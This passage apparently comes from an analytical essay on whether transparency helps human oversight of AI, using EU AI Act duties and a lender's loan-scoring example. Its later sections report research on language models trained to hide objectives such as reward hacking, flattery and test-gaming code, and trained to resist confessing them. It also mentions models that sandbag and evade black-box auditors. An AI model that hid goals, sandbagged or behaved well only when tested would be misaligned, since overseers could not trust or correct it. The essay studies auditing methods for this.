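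Another reply is that human oversight is only one of several safeguards. The Act also has rules on accuracy, data quality and bias, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain despite those rules. But overseers then have to find the faults that everyone else has missed, which are likely to be hard to detect.

Overseers also hear complaints, and Green's argument is weaker against that job. Suppose an applicant writes that the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else with the same name. The officer needs to check the record and have the power to correct the score, but he doesn't need to be good at spotting bad predictions. Abolishing human review because people are poor at catching errors unaided would also remove this way of correcting mistakes.

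### Do the null results undermine Article 14?

One view is that the null results cast doubt on legal duties of human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on people to interpret an output, notice when it is wrong and override it. In the studies, participants given a model they could read mostly used it no better than one they couldn't, and sometimes corrected its errors less. If reading the entire model doesn't help, a provider's "interpretation tools" are unlikely to help either.

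On the other view, these experiments never tested oversight in the legal sense. Participants in the apartment experiment had no training in when the model fails and no power to suspend it. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support because disclosure alone is not oversight. The results therefore show only what happens when an organisation discloses a model and does nothing else.

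The second view is right about the law. The apartment warning and the 2025 re-analysis of experiments with feedback also give it some support, since both suggest that people oversee a model better when they get help beyond the display.

But a lack of training, time and authority can't explain every bad result, since the fashion company's allocators had experience and the authority to overrule the algorithm. If it explains the others, overseers who have all three should correct more errors when they can read the model.

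On balance, the null results undermine the approach of complying with Article 14 by displaying the model's reasoning and presuming that effective oversight follows. They don't show that effective oversight is impossible. The law also doesn't require a person and a model together to predict more accurately than the model alone. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so overseers who prevented a few serious mistakes could satisfy it even if they slightly lowered average accuracy. A deployer would have to measure whether overseers do prevent such mistakes.

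### A lender with a readable score

We assume that the lender with the five-line loan card is based in the EU, built the card itself, and puts it into use after December 2027. We also assume that the card counts as an AI system, since an algorithm learned its points from past loans. Loan officers see each applicant's score and make the final decision.

| Task | Does readability help? | What evidence would the lender still need? |
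|---|---|---|
| Explain a refusal (Article 86) | Yes, because the lender can state the exact calculation | Applicants who read the explanation can name what counted against them and spot a wrong entry |
| State the card's limits (Article 13) | Partly, because a reader can see that it ignores savings | Error rates on recent loans, overall and by group |
| Keep officers alert to automation bias (Article 14) | Doubtful | How often officers accept scores that the lender knows to be wrong |
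| Enable officers to override well (Article 14) | Unknown | The shares of wrong and right decisions that they reverse |
| Appoint competent officers with authority (Article 26) | Slightly, because a short card is quicker to teach | Test results after training, time per file, and whether managers punish overrides |
| Monitor the card (Article 26) | Plausibly | Whether analysts find planted faults |

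A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is deemed to meet the Act's monitoring duty (the last row). For banks, compliance with this part of the Act therefore depends on expert review, as in the United States.

Before first using the card, the lender must also assess its likely effect on fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities. The assessment must describe how the lender will implement human oversight and handle complaints. It doesn't have to show that the oversight works, and Green worries about this kind of gap.

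Evidence about override decisions needs two numbers, because an officer who reverses everything will catch every error. Let w be the share of applications that the card gets wrong, h the share of those that officers put right, and f the share of correct decisions that officers wrongly reverse. With N applications, the number of errors they remove is:

net errors removed = N × [w × h − (1 − w) × f]

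Oversight reduces errors only if h / f is greater than (1 − w) / w. For a card that is wrong 10% of the time, officers must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. Here are two invented sets of results for 10,000 applications:

| What officers see | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 30% of 1,000 = 300 | 2% of 9,000 = 180 | 120 |
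| Score and card | 40% of 1,000 = 400 | 5% of 9,000 = 450 | −50 |

The officers who see the card catch more of its mistakes, and the lender ends up with more bad decisions. Something like this may have happened at the fashion company. A lender that reported only the first column would appear to have strong evidence for transparency. (The sum treats all errors as equal. A lender that thinks wrongly refusing someone is worse than making a bad loan should weight them differently.)

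The lender can't get these numbers from its ordinary records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could mix planted files into the officers' real work. Some would have a wrong score for a reason that a careful officer could discover, such as a missed payment copied from another customer's account, and others would have a correct score that looks surprising. The lender would have to intercept these files before anyone acted on them, and keep the usual deadlines and caseload, since the fraud study showed how much a realistic setting can matter.

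Such a trial would be much cheaper than the expert audit experiment described earlier. If the lender wants to detect the same improvement, from 30% of planted errors to 50%, and gives each officer 20 of them, the earlier formula with a correlation of 0.2 gives the number of officers per group:

93 × [1 + 19 × 0.2] / 20 ≈ 23

A large bank could recruit 46 loan officers for a study. It could add a third group who see the score and an automatic alert on unusual files. On present evidence, the alert may help more than the card does.

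The same trial would show how heavily the officers rely on the score, which can matter in law. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A lender that buys its scores from an agency can't assume that having an officer make the final decision avoids the rules on automated decisions, particularly if the officer almost always agrees with the score.

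If officers make better decisions without the card, the lender can show them only the score, provided they still understand its limits. If officers reverse too many correct decisions in every group, the lender can't ban overrides, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard the output in any particular situation. It could ask for a written reason and a second opinion for overrides, then run the trial again to see whether that helped.

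## What follows for the oversight of more capable AI systems?

Seeing eight weights did not help people correct an apartment-pricing model. It is reasonable to conclude that seeing inside a large language model, which has billions of weights, won't help an overseer who reads along while the model works and approves each output. That conclusion doesn't extend to specialists who have the whole model, software for studying it and plenty of time. Researchers have gathered some direct evidence about investigators with tools by planting flaws in language models and counting how often the investigators find them.

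### Reading along or taking the model apart

Suppose the lender replaces its card with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision. An employee approves the recommendations, and her screen lists the internal features that were most active in each case. She is much like the people who priced apartments, except that she has more to read and less idea of what a normal list looks like. The user studies give little reason to expect the list to help her and some reason to fear it will distract her.

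She could instead read the model's written reasoning, the ordinary-language text that many models produce before an answer. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that standard training does not tie this text to the computation behind the answer, so a model can write a plausible argument and reach its answer some other way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

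Unlike the employee, a specialist can switch off one part of the model, run it again and see what changes, or use software to search thousands of parts for the few that matter. She doesn't need to hold the whole model in her head, so the number of weights is less of a problem for her. The apartment experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well she would do.

### Can anyone build a language model that people can read?

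Leading language models are not inherently interpretable in the way the loan card is, because nobody can read their weights and work out what they will write next.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts to build inherently interpretable language models into five families. Some models use operations with a clear mathematical form, as GAMs do. Others tie internal units to named concepts, keep different meanings in separate parts of the model's internal representation, divide the work among specialised modules, or make most connections inactive. The survey lists a drawback for every family, such as less expressive power, a need for labelled data or harder training.

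In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models). A zero weight makes a connection inactive, and a neuron with few active connections is easier to trace. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each one deleted every part of the model it didn't need. The remaining "circuits" were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

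The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another responds differently to single and double ones, and a later component copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

A circuit for counting brackets gives better evidence that reading a model can reveal faults. The researchers found that the circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. More text dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

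Reading the model raised a suspicion and a test confirmed it, which is what supporters of transparency hope for. But the team chose its three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Nobody checked whether a good tester would have found the same failures without seeing the circuit.

These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and says that training a leading model this way will be infeasible. It hopes instead that small readable models will show researchers what to look for in large ones.

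### How much of a sparse model has a reliable description?

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds across all the text a model handles. Their software sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a rule for when the weight matters, for example "after a verb of speaking". The software scores the rule as follows:

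recovery = 1 − (error with the weight active only where the rule applies − normal error) / D

inverse = 1 − (error with the weight active only where the rule does not apply − normal error) / D

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

D is the increase in the model's error when a weight is set to zero everywhere. Suppose D is 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves 0.001 of that increase, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.008, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, which here is 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would have perfect recovery without explaining anything.

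The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Rule works on the text it came from | Rule works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models are clearly easier to describe, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best one have no reliable short description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

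The difference between the columns should worry anyone who interprets models professionally. About one weight in eight in Pythia-70m had a description that seemed to work, but almost none of those descriptions passed the stricter test on new text. The clinicians and data scientists who made up explanations for odd curves had no such test to check their explanations.

### A larger model with labelled concepts

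Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is far larger than the sparse models, with eight billion parameters. Just before it produces a word, it passes its internal state through a layer of concepts. Madsen and colleagues gave 33,732 of these concepts labels before training, mostly for topics but also for things like tone. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* adds that the model learned roughly 100,000 more on its own. The score for each possible next word, y, is a sum:

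score(y) = φ1(y) + ... + φn(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is one concept's contribution to the word, and ρ is whatever the concepts leave out. These terms add up as they do in a GAM, but the inputs are much harder to check. A loan officer can look up whether an applicant missed a payment, whereas the strength of a concept in Steerling-8B comes from a large network that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

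The loss of accuracy seems modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the models got larger. These are the developer's own measurements, and eight billion parameters is small for a language model.

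A forum post about the release of *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection seems wrong for the final step, where each concept's contribution is added to the word scores, so changing a concept changes the scores by a known amount.

The labels are a more serious problem. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even though the model's arithmetic would be exact, an auditor checking for sex discrimination would see only the label "sports".

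Guide Labs tested its concept labels on people. Nine annotators saw lists of the words most associated with 100 concepts and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, people rated the company's labels at least about as highly as names written by other annotators. So the labels mostly make sense, but Guide Labs didn't ask the annotators to find anything wrong with the model.

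Auditing just its labelled concepts would also take an auditor almost 1,700 hours at the German hospital team's pace of three minutes per term, and each concept can affect every word in the vocabulary.

### What happened when investigators looked for planted flaws?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

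The result shows that skilled people can find a planted flaw, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access helps. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, each team would have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The organisers can't repeat the exercise with the same teams, because those teams now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to reveal its behaviour when asked.

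The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
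| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator fixes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

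The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals, while honesty steering, which does, performed worst. The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, which were trained on documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the average success rate by more than three percentage points.

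Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features people can label, gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. But the team had used that model, along with 11 others, to develop its tools, and the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

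### Why good evidence didn't help

Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigating agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed to the planted habit of writing code that only passes the tests. The agent asked general coding questions and missed the habit. The data scientist who saw the jump at age 38 and decided that it made sense made a similar mistake.

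Other tools distracted the agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted effort on those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own.

The benchmark resembles the planted-fault experiment proposed earlier for loan models. But every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rates don't penalise false alarms. With only 14 behaviours, a difference of a few points between tools means little. The investigator was a small AI model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of support to matter less as agents improve. They add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops naturally.

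The benchmark also tests post hoc tools on black boxes, so it doesn't test the case for inherently interpretable language models. Researchers could plant the same flaws in Steerling-8B and in an ordinary model of similar ability, then compare how often investigators find them in each.

### When the reader is an AI system

If AI agents do more of the auditing, a transparent model might need to be readable by them instead of by people. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents prediction models designed for this purpose. Like the loan card, these models work on tables. Each prints a text description of itself, and a language model has to answer questions from that text alone.

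The 200 questions are much like those in the user studies. Some ask what the model would predict for a given input, others which input matters most, and others what would have to change to produce a given output. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the prediction model, trying to improve both its accuracy and the share of questions the reader got right. The team hid 157 of the questions from the coding agent.

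Among existing models, those with short descriptions again did well. The reader got 69% of the hidden questions right for ordinary linear regression but only 49% for the Explainable Boosting Machine, the kind of model that the German hospital's clinicians had inspected. The clinicians had plots, which are easier for people to read than a long printout. The reader got only 17% right for TabPFN, an accurate black box, but 71% for a new model, HingeEBM, whose predictions were nearly as accurate as TabPFN's.

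The new models also seemed useful in practice. The team gave four AI agents 13 datasets, each with a research question that experts had already analysed, and had another language model grade the agents' analyses. Access to the new models raised the average grade by 8% for the strongest agent and by 73% for the weakest. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models helped the strongest one slightly but did not significantly help the weaker ones.

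Part of this success came from making the printed descriptions less faithful to the models. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but uses a more complicated calculation to make its predictions, so the agent reads an approximation, which is what Rudin objects to in post hoc explanations. The printed descriptions of some of the other models included answers to the test questions. This cheating became clear when those models did much worse on the hidden questions.

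If the lender used an agent like this, its credit analyst would no longer have to simulate the model, but would need to know how often the agent reads the model correctly and how often it raises false alarms. The applicant would gain nothing directly. If refused, she would still need an explanation she can follow, and Singh and colleagues did not measure whether people can read the new models.

### Judging interpretation as a form of evaluation

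*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that interpretation should count as a way to evaluate a model, alongside tests of its outputs. Two models can score the same on every test while one relies on a shortcut that will fail later. But the paper would count a claim about a model's internals only if it is falsifiable, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts something about how the model will behave on new inputs.

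Its main example is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the program choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. Both readings fit all the training data, so telling them apart requires a new kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor.

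The paper rates four families of methods against these conditions. The ratings are its writers' judgments and not measurements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, the approach behind Steerling-8B | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the parts of the input that the model weighted most | No | No | No |
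| Probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in the model's internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three conditions. The bracket-counting circuit provides a good example of a predictive claim, because the researchers said how the model would fail on long lists before they saw it happen.

These conditions are stricter than requiring an explanation to seem clear, and an auditor can apply them to one finding at a time. Researchers still need comparisons such as the one in *AuditBench* to learn whether looking inside a model works better than testing its behaviour.

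### Should overseers insist on seeing inside?

Some people fear that untested transparency gives false assurance. A provider could show regulators a screen of labelled concepts and present it as the kind of interpretation tool that Article 14 mentions. Regulators might then believe that someone is in control, even if the screen has never helped anyone catch a fault. The worry is realistic given the results above, which show that a label can be incomplete, a description can fit the text it came from but not new text, and a tool that uses a model's internals can lead an investigator to pursue faults that don't exist.

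Others reply that overseers need access to internals because a model's behaviour can mislead them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. A model that behaves well whenever it is tested will pass any test of its behaviour. The success of black-box tools in *AuditBench* doesn't refute this argument, because those tools worked by getting the models to reveal something about the planted behaviour.

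The second argument is a good reason to give investigators access to a model's internals and to fund better tools, but such access is not yet a reason to feel safe from being misled. The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. On those models, no tool, whether or not it looked inside the model, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

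A developer could measure how much access to its model's internals helps people find flaws. Before release, it would plant flaws in the model and ask outside investigators to find them, giving only some of them access to the internals. If the investigators with access did no better than the others, a regulator would have no grounds for accepting that access as a safeguard, however detailed it was.
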